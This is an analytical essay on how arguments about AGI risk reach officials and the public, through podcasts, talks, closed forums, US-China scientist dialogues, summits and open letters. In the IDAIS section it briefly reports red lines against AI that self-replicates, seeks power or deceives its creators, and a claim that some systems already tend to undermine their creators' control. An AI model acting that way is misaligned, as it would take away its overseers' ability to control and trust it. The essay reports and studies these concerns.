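Faggella's guests have mostly kept the phrase "worthy successor" but changed what it means. The title of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's episode describes the successor as "a wiser, AI-powered civilization", which is rather different from a machine that replaces people. The astronomer Martin Rees's episode is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Two listeners could therefore both favour a "worthy successor" while wanting opposite outcomes.

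The Trajectory has gradually shifted its focus to the Worthy Successor idea. Of the 53 entries in an episode list, 26 are from the Worthy Successor series and 11 are on AGI governance, and the 13 most recent are all Worthy Successor. A congressional aide who subscribed for the governance interviews would since have heard a cosmologist, an evolutionary biologist and several philosophers.

### How an interview puts a position on record

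Faggella first chooses a guest, so an official who turns to the interviews for the range of informed opinion gets Faggella's idea of that range. His governance guests have included a Google DeepMind policy specialist, a former Microsoft research chief, a UN official and Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI.

He then asks a set of questions. The notes to The Trajectory's *Sébastien Krier*, the first governance episode, list four:

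- How important is AGI governance now, on a scale of 1 to 10?
- What should it attempt to do?
- What might it look like in practice?
- What should innovators and regulators do now?

Asking every guest the same questions makes their answers comparable, and the rating is numerical. With enough guests, the interviews would amount to a small expert survey, though one person picked the sample. Faggella may not have kept to the list, since the notes for a later governance guest, Xue Lan, give the show's three general questions instead.

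The guest's answer is now public, and colleagues, journalists and rivals can quote it. It counts as a public position, the third step on the outcome ladder, although a guest speaking in a personal capacity doesn't commit an employer to anything.

Finally, Faggella publishes the full recording, a short description and a written article with highlights. Most busy people will only see the short versions, and these contain mistakes. For example, the notes to The Trajectory's *Max Tegmark* list Tegmark as the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, which was Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

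### Krier, Xue and Beridze

Krier's 90-minute interview, "Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff", came out in November 2024. Its title suggests monitoring AI closely rather than halting it. He was more specific on another podcast, Justified Posteriors, in the episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. Speaking for himself rather than for Google DeepMind, he explained why alignment has gone better than expected. He also discussed a world in which AI agents constantly bargain on people's behalf. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people can settle many conflicts privately if bargaining is cheap enough, and AI agents might make it very cheap. On that view, negotiation could replace some of the work of governing AI.

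Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University and a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance. In The Trajectory's *Dean Xue Lan* (2025), he argued that AGI governance has to be a network that adapts as the technology changes. The UN would set frameworks among countries, while companies, safety institutes and industry associations would do much of the remaining work. He helped develop the Chinese idea of "agile governance", which he explained in Sinica's *Agile Governance* as a response to AI moving faster than regulators can.

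Irakli Beridze runs the AI and robotics centre at UNICRI, a UN institute that studies crime and justice, and used to work for the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In The Trajectory's *Irakli Beridze* (2025), published a week after Xue's interview, he warned against using that body as a model for governing AI. He argued that chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and in the end unwanted, whereas advanced AI has many uses, is improving fast, and everyone wants it. He thinks this makes AI both harder and more urgent to govern.

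Beridze's argument is a problem for Xue's proposal, though the two don't contradict each other. A framework works best when countries want to be rid of the thing it restricts, and they don't want to be rid of AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) identified three weaknesses in the UN's recent AI efforts: too little money, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the difficulty of enforcing anything. A multilayered network might get around the shortage of money, since companies can pay for their own part, but it wouldn't do much about the rivalry.

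Guests from earlier in the series disagree more sharply. The title of Connor Leahy's episode of The Trajectory refers to "slamming the brakes" on the AGI arms race, and Miotti wants a global ban on AI that could outsmart humans. The title of former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie's episode includes "Industry First, Regulators Later". Each spoke to Faggella in a separate episode, so Faggella can put one guest's argument to the next, but the first guest isn't there to reply.

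It would also be hard to hold Xue and Beridze to their positions as the notes summarise them. Xue has backed firmer proposals elsewhere, as a member of an expert panel with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Millennium Project's *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) sets out what the panel wants from the UN General Assembly, starting with a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warnings. Governments can accept or refuse that proposal, and a year later anyone can check whether the observatory exists.

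### Podcasts with other aims

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, has a podcast that goes further into policy detail. In September 2025 one of its hosts, Luisa Rodriguez, interviewed Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027".

Kokotajlo wanted an agreement between the United States and China, but assumed that neither would trust the other to keep it. He therefore asked for more research on hardware that would let each side check the other's compliance. The hardware would have to show where the chips are and whether they are switched on, which he thought relatively easy. It would also have to distinguish training a new model, which an agreement might ban, from running an existing one, which it might allow. The hardest part would be doing all this cheaply and without leaking state secrets. These requirements are specific enough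 for a government to budget research for them, unlike a general call for cooperation.

He also called a last-minute slowdown a "terrifying path", which went further than the scenario's own disclaimer about its happier ending. 80,000 Hours publishes a summary, highlights and a transcript with each recording, so people can find passages like these without listening to the whole interview.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its podcast is closer to that work. As a guest, Miotti argued for a ban and discussed industry lobbying and what citizens could do. The institute also interviews people who don't share its aims. In the episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), Faggella had about 15 minutes to explain the worthy successor, in a conversation that also covered open-source AI and which industries use AI. Faggella, Miotti and Leahy have all appeared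 on both shows. The shows' audiences probably overlap, so adding them together would count many listeners twice.

Reliable audience figures are scarce. The Trajectory's episode list gives running times but no listener numbers. One hosting platform shows 5,100 plays for the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, but that excludes plays on YouTube, Spotify and Apple. 80,000 Hours mentions a million early readers, but that figure is for "AI 2027", not the interview.

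New York Times podcasts reach people who would not look for a show about AGI. In March 2025 Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan disliked the term AGI but expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. Klein pressed him on what the government had prepared for people who might lose their jobs, and his answers had little substance. In an essay, Buchanan could have left that subject out. He had left office in January, however, and former officials can speak more freely than serving ones but can no longer do much about the problems they admit.

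### Whether listeners change their minds

Podcast listeners tend to trust what they hear. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 87% of Americans who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. But listeners may trust a show because they chose one that suits them.

Experiments on television show why it matters that people can choose what to watch. For their book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson made some people watch partisan news and let others switch to entertainment. The news had less effect overall when people could switch, because many of those it might have influenced stopped watching. Someone who finishes a two-hour interview about the posthuman future has almost certainly thought about AI before.

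Familiarity with a host might make an interview more persuasive. The communication researchers Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes found in 2005 that students became less prejudiced towards gay men after watching television series with likeable gay characters. They compared this to the effect of meeting people in person. If podcasts work similarly, a host whom people hear every fortnight should be more persuasive than a guest who appears once. But the students were watching television, and their attitudes concerned a group of people rather than a policy. A more direct test would be to randomly assign people to hear either an AGI interview or an unrelated one of the same length, and ask for their views again a month later.

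Evidence of an effect on policy is weaker still. The published notes to the interviews with Krier, Xue, Beridze and Kokotajlo don't link any of the interviews to a government decision. Even if a government adopted Xue's ideas, the podcast probably wouldn't be the cause, because he was advising on AI governance long before Faggella invited him.

### Recording disagreement or resolving it

Interviews of this kind mostly display disagreement. An official can still learn from them that some serious people favour a ban and others rapid adoption, and roughly why. Some hosts look for disagreement. Liron Shapira debated Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, on whether superintelligence could kill everyone and whether alignment is just "good parenting". Goertzel's episode of The Trajectory had a gentler subject, "the primordial soup of AGI minds". A debate is better than an interview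 at finding the claim on which two people differ, but it gives neither of them much reason to concede in front of an audience.

Testing whether a conversation produces agreement requires asking people the same question before and after they hear from each other. David Wood, a British futurist, tried this with an online questionnaire, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*. Like the study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, it was a Delphi survey, but anyone who believed they had something to contribute could answer. Every few weeks he published the comments he thought most useful, and earlier participants could then revise their answers. The rounds were to continue until they produced little that was new. He hoped to reach consensus on some questions and, on others, to clarify the disagreement and identify research that might settle it.

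One question asked how likely it was that, within ten years of AGI's creation, an incident involving AI would rapidly kill at least a billion people. A participant named Simon chose 1%, because he thought AI would need huge numbers of robot bodies to do it. Tony Czarnecki thought extinction almost certain if AGI escaped human control without human values. Another participant, Neil, argued that halting AI would increase the danger, because a powerful system would then arrive all at once, with no earlier ones to learn from. Other participants can examine and answer these reasons. Simon, for example, could have changed his figure if someone had persuaded him that an AI could do the damage through people.

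The method has its own weaknesses. Wood's participants volunteered, and he chose which comments the others saw. The options for when AGI would arrive jumped from 50 years to "beyond 2200", so anyone who expected it in the 2100s had no suitable option. People in Delphi surveys may also move towards the group's view just to conform, which is hard to distinguish from persuasion unless they explain why they moved. Several participants disputed the definition of AGI in the first question, so they may not have been estimating the same thing in later questions.

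Still, Wood's questionnaire could have influenced a formal proposal. He planned to use the results in a study by the Millennium Project, a network of futurists. The Millennium Project's *ANI to AGI Governance Study Phase 1*, which the Future of Life Institute helped fund, gathered experts' answers as the basis for another Delphi survey and a set of scenarios. Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, later chaired the UN expert panel to which Xue belongs. This doesn't prove that any answer to the questionnaire shaped the panel's request for an observatory, but the questionnaire, the study and the request are all written down, so a researcher could compare them and look for ideas that passed from one to the next.

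## Public talks, closed meetings and government summits

Organisers hold public talks to persuade newcomers and closed meetings so that officials and experts can speak freely, while governments hold summits to agree on a text. The success of each kind of event should be judged separately, because a speaker can persuade an audience without any official hearing about it, and ministers can sign a text that changes nothing.

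### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised its case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

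The two men also asked the audience the same questions in an anonymous poll before and after the event, and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

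About 180 people attended. The first survey had 129 responses and the second had 113, and Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people who answered both. With each range counted as its midpoint, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The paper's abstract gives this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

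The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the topic. The groups gave similar estimates before the talk, so the experts had as much room to move up as the newcomers. The experts had probably heard the arguments already. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts also got more out of the objections. That is possible, but only two of the ten moved down, which could easily be chance.

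Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might also mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker makes people overconfident about a subject that is new to them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before Soares spoke, their mean estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although those researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. The talk seems to work best on people new to the topic, but only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about it.

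There was no control group either. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting hypothesis than if people were equally likely to move up or down. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of sitting in a room where the expected answer was obvious. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. A comparison group, such as the audience of another lecture in the same series, would have helped to measure that pressure.

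Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the results show what people thought within minutes of the event. The paper does not list this or the lack of a control group among its limitations. Soares, who wants to persuade people that the risk is high, was the speaker and a co-author, and Kestin was on stage with him. They disclose both roles, but an outside team would have had less reason to hope for a rise.

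The table has its own weakness because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the talk. People whom Soares had just surprised might have decided that they had known only a little beforehand, which alone would produce part of the pattern. So the study gives decent evidence that a talk can slightly shift a sympathetic audience's views for an evening, and weaker evidence about whose views shift most. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether anyone now supported a particular policy.

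### The Pro-Human Assembly

A coalition event is also public, but its organisers mainly want politicians outside the room to notice who is willing to appear together. On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people attended, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

The institute had been preparing since at least January, when it wrote the preamble to *Keep The Future Human* (2026), dated from New Orleans. In the preamble, it criticizes a "race to replace" people in their jobs, decisions and relationships, and an "influential fringe" that would replace humanity itself. This fringe seems to include Faggella, whom the institute had interviewed on its podcast. In March, the institute issued 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies should be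 held responsible for the harm it does.

The assembly drew a more varied group than most political causes could. Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, spoke directly after Sanders. Common Dreams listed a Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, among the scheduled speakers, along with several Democrats, two union presidents and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

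Curi (2026) noted in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but much less on what these should be. Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running, ban superintelligence and negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and send Chinese researchers home from American laboratories. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon also thought Congress would be too slow and asked for executive action.

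The two programmes partly undermine each other, because a treaty needs China's cooperation and Bannon wants as little contact with China as possible. Casar tried to reconcile them by arguing that export controls could slow dangerous AI abroad while American safeguards made a treaty easier to reach. China might well see the controls as a reason not to sign.

The assembly may still have been useful because it made agreement visible. Casar told the audience that he had sometimes held back "for fear of sounding alarmist". If many politicians worry in private, each may stay quiet for fear of being the only one. A public event can turn that private worry into common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. After Sanders and Bannon had shared a stage, a member of either party could voice worries about AI without looking disloyal to their side.

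Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, but she had other reasons to speak up that week. Amodei's essay had come out three days before the event, and Sanders had held a Senate briefing on AI dangers the week before.

The people with the most power to act had already refused to do so. Trump called an AI takeover a "HOAX" the day before the assembly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. The House was about to vote on an AI bill, but it dealt with electricity prices near data centres, which voters can see on their bills.

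### Eighty people in the Capitol

Almost exactly a year earlier, on 18 September 2025, the Future of Life Institute had helped to arrange a much quieter event, a forum on AGI inside the US Capitol. It held the forum with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the event. About 80 people attended from government, national security bodies, universities, industry and campaign groups. They included two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from the research organisations RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

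The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An official can then admit that the government has no plan without being named in the news. But readers can't tell whether "several speakers warned" refers to generals or campaigners. FAS wrote the summary and the Future of Life Institute paid for the event and the report, so readers have to rely on the organisers' account of how broadly people agreed.

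According to FAS, participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could seriously threaten the economy, national security and global stability. They disagreed about when AGI might arrive and what the term means. One speaker defined it as "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that could leave governments permanently unsure what was true, and a third as a system that automates AI research. Several wanted the government to watch for specific abilities, such as working alone for long periods, instead of relying on academic tests.

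Given the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, the panelists looked for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking whenever it does. They were also sceptical of the USCC's proposed Manhattan Project for AI. They argued that the original project depended on secrecy and central control, whereas private companies do most AI research and much of it is open and international. They thought competition between companies was driving the race more than any government strategy, and that China cared more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching AGI first.

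FAS drew up six options after the discussion:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on warning signs;
- build the government's own capacity to test AI models and set safety standards;
- run war games and write contingency plans, including for a loss of control;
- set up trusted channels through which companies can report incidents;
- create a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center;
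- work more closely with allies, especially those that supply AI hardware.

These are FAS's options, and FAS says participants don't necessarily endorse them. None of the options would slow AI down, which probably made them easier to agree on. A person can support a war game while thinking AGI is 30 years away, or while wanting the United States to build it first. The forum discussed how to prepare and avoided the question of how to restrain the industry. At the assembly a year later, speakers who wanted to restrain it couldn't agree on how.

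It is hard to tell what the officials did with the options. Foster was on the schedule for the Pro-Human Assembly, but he may have accepted both invitations because he was already interested. A later policy resembling one of the six options would not prove that the options influenced it. In July 2026, Oxford researchers briefed British MPs on how little of the AI computing capacity on British soil the country controls. A parliamentary committee published a report on technology sovereignty the next day, and Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) noted that the report's conclusions "closely echo" the research. The briefing almost certainly came too late to influence the report. The research might have reached the committee earlier, or the two groups might have come to the same view separately.

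### Scientists from rival countries

When governments distrust each other, people without official posts can sometimes talk more easily. Diplomats call these unofficial talks "track II" diplomacy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*. It focuses on meetings about catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, attended by people from American and Chinese institutions. The participants are mostly technical experts, and none are official representatives.

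Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the first government summit on AI safety. Participants sign a statement at the end of each meeting.

In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued a statement in Beijing proposing "red lines" for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Its red lines prohibit AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or carries out cyberattacks.

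A red line is only useful if someone can tell when an AI developer has crossed it. The next meeting, held in Venice six months later, took up that problem. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to prepare jointly for emergencies, require developers to show that their systems are safe, and fund research into how to check those claims independently. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists focused on deception by AI systems. According to IDAIS, they wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and they called for red lines that an international body could verify.

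The statement from the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, focused instead on cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists expected people with very few resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of a state within a year. In the full text, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release delayed. The scientists wanted these thresholds in a legal compact because they thought voluntary commitments alone were not enough. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of several future risks.

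Perhaps the scientists wrote about the most immediate danger. The change also makes agreement easier, because Washington and Beijing both want to keep such weapons from terrorists, whereas a red line on self-improving AI would restrict their own companies. For governments that want AI to grow, the scientists added that a serious disaster could set AI back as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. The Hugging Face break-in three months later was a cyberattack with no terrorist behind it, so the two kinds of risk may be harder to separate than the London statement suggests.

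### Did any government use the statements?

The organisers report friendly receptions. In Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement from the research group FAR.AI. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai. This is the organisers' own account, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

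*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, makes a stronger claim. It credits meetings of this kind with consensus statements that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", and gives the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples, but it doesn't name the negotiations. The footnote cites a paper on promising topics for US-China talks, whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. He is well placed to know and may be right, but his paper isn't independent confirmation.

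The same report mentions a November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Beijing red lines concern AI that helps people *build* such weapons, so the agreement doesn't seem to be copied from them.

There is better evidence that the meetings could influence official texts through the people who signed their statements, several of whom have held positions in which they write or advise on such texts. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed in Beijing and Venice, as did a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. An OECD official signed at Ditchley, and two people from a Chinese state research academy signed in Shanghai. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned to summarise the science. Haas described this route to influence. But these people held their views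 before they met, and might have brought them to their official work anyway.

Contact with foreigners seems to have helped people in China who already wanted an AI safety body. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. The inclusion of senior Chinese figures in the Bletchley summit and in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement helped their cause, though the Endowment also considers China's domestic priorities important in explaining the association's creation.

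Chinese leaders now use similar language. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control", and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. The scientists in Venice had asked for something similar. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech, but it also dates China's willingness to cooperate on AI to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. MIRI collected the quotations to show that an agreement is possible, so it had no reason to include discouraging ones. Similar wording is weaker evidence that the dialogues influenced policy than a draft that changed after a meeting, or a negotiator who could say where a clause came from, would be.

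### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments began their own series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in light of them, but did not promise to limit what anyone could build.

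The Bletchley Declaration was still remarkable for its time, because earlier that year the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe had appeared mainly in open letters and signed statements. The Bletchley summit also started the work that became the International AI Safety Report.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to the theme of safety, according to techUK, a British trade association. Ten countries and the EU said in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) that they intended to use assessments such as the safety report to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". A wider group of ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which an AI model's risks would be severe, and to prepare proposals for the following summit.

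Companies made the most precise promises at Seoul. Sixteen of them voluntarily pledged to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish plans for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. ITU reports the results from a civil society tracker that checked after the deadline in February 2025. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. That is a poor result, but the companies' promises were precise enough to score, which would be very hard to do for the promises that governments made.

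The Paris summit, which its organisers called the AI Action Summit, was the turning point. France wanted to use it to attract investment. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on access to AI, jobs, sustainability and trust, but it contained no thresholds for severe risk. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign.

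Britain also refused to sign, although it had started the series of summits. It complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not cover national security well enough. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn in British policy, and also credits Britain with helping to build consensus for the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the summit texts, the treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but it mainly protects rights and largely exempts national security.

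India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, again including both the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They supported voluntary efforts to share AI tools, train workers and widen access to computing power. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* reports on a session about why discussion of safety should move beyond technical questions. Its *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* covers another session, in which Eileen Donahoe warned that AI governance was fragmented and had few guardrails. She argued that middle powers could shape AI safety by pooling their money and markets.

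So the number of signatories grew while attention to extreme risk shrank. One explanation is that a text 80 governments can accept will leave out whatever divides them. Another is that the hosts changed. Britain cared about frontier risks in 2023, France wanted investment and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. The change of government in Washington must also have mattered, because no host could expect Trump's officials to sign a text about catastrophe. Under any of these explanations, officials could still have found the warnings convincing, but the outcome disappointed people who had hoped Bletchley would lead step by step to binding limits.

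New Delhi also took place five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so its declaration is a poor guide to what governments would sign now. The United States and China have since moved further apart in AI diplomacy, judging by the title of *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At the Shanghai conference where Xi warned about loss of control, for example, the leaders listed first in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) came from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, none of which trains the most advanced AI models.

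## Open letters and signed statements

An open letter needs only an author and willing signers, whereas dozens of governments have to accept a summit declaration. Most signers already held the letter's views before they read it, and their names add no new argument. A letter can still matter even if it changes no reader's mind, because readers learn what other people think, as they did from the Pro-Human Assembly.

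Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group hold a view but keep quiet because they wrongly believe the others disagree. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the AI industry this way when his group published its statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he said it was a common misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers", and that many people in fact expressed concern privately. He called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

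Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues showed this in an experiment in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, published in 2020. Most of the young married men they surveyed supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure, without arguing about whether women should work, and those men became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

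A public list of signatories also lets the people who see it know that others see it too. Suppose two executives at rival companies both want to slow down, and a friend privately tells each of them what the other thinks. Neither knows that the friend has spoken to the other, so each may still expect the other to race. If both sign the same public letter, that doubt goes away and their views become common knowledge.

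People who write and sign AI statements use the term "common knowledge" themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aims, according to its preamble, to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute gave a similar aim for its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 letter by employees of AI companies.

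### How one person can decide what a hundred do

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how far visible support can differ from private opinion. In his model each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. If a hundred AI researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the researcher with threshold 0 signs a letter even if no one else has. The researcher with threshold 1 then signs, which brings the total to two and leads the researcher with threshold 2 to sign, and so on until all hundred have signed.

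If the researcher with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first researcher would still sign, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the letter would end up with one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A survey would find practically the same opinions in both groups, but a journalist who saw only the letters would think that the original group was united and that the new one had a single member with a fringe view.

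The organiser of the failed letter could rescue it by persuading any one other person to sign at the start. Two signatures are enough for both researchers with threshold 2, which brings the total to at least three, and the rest then follow. Early signers matter far more than late ones, since losing the researcher with threshold 99 would reduce the total by only one signature.

Real signers also care who has signed, but they seldom see the names arrive one by one, because organisers usually collect signatures in private and then publish a long list. The Future of Life Institute did this in March 2023 with its letter calling for a pause in AI development. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and that the remaining signers first heard of it when they were asked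 to sign. The letter leaked early, and some people maliciously added false names. In Granovetter's model, a false name near the top of a list can do a lot of harm by drawing in real people who would otherwise have waited.

*Pacing the Frontier* also gathered most of its support before the public saw it. A copy of the list from launch day, 28 July 2026, has 1,134 signers, and the letter had 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Publishing the names doesn't seem to have prompted a large number of new signatures by then. Of the launch-day signers, 267 were anonymous. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but they don't reassure an employee who is waiting for a particular colleague to sign.

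Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's widely read AI blog, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The others may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never heard of the letter. Under Granovetter's model, their silence is not reliable evidence of their opinions.

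The public response to similar warnings can also vary widely. Fortune (2026) compared posts by three researchers who resigned from AI companies. Jan Leike's complaint in May 2024 that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Fortune overstated the similarity when it called Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, since Leike was complaining about a company's priorities and Coxon was warning that AI could kill everyone. Sharma's warning was closer to Coxon's but drew about a hundredth of the views. The Hugging Face break-in happened between Sharma's post and Coxon's, and may have made people more willing to share such a warning.

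### Four texts

| Text | Wording | Signers | Demand | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several paragraphs, including a list of policies | Over 30,000 people, among them Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | One sentence of 22 words | Scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Governments discussed catastrophic risk at Bletchley; the companies carried on |
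| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | One sentence of 30 words | Over 50,000 people, from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon | Prohibit superintelligence until it has scientific and public support | Bills to ban it in Britain and the United States in September 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Two paragraphs and a request | Over 1,300 employees of AI companies, including several chief scientists | US support for developing tools to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

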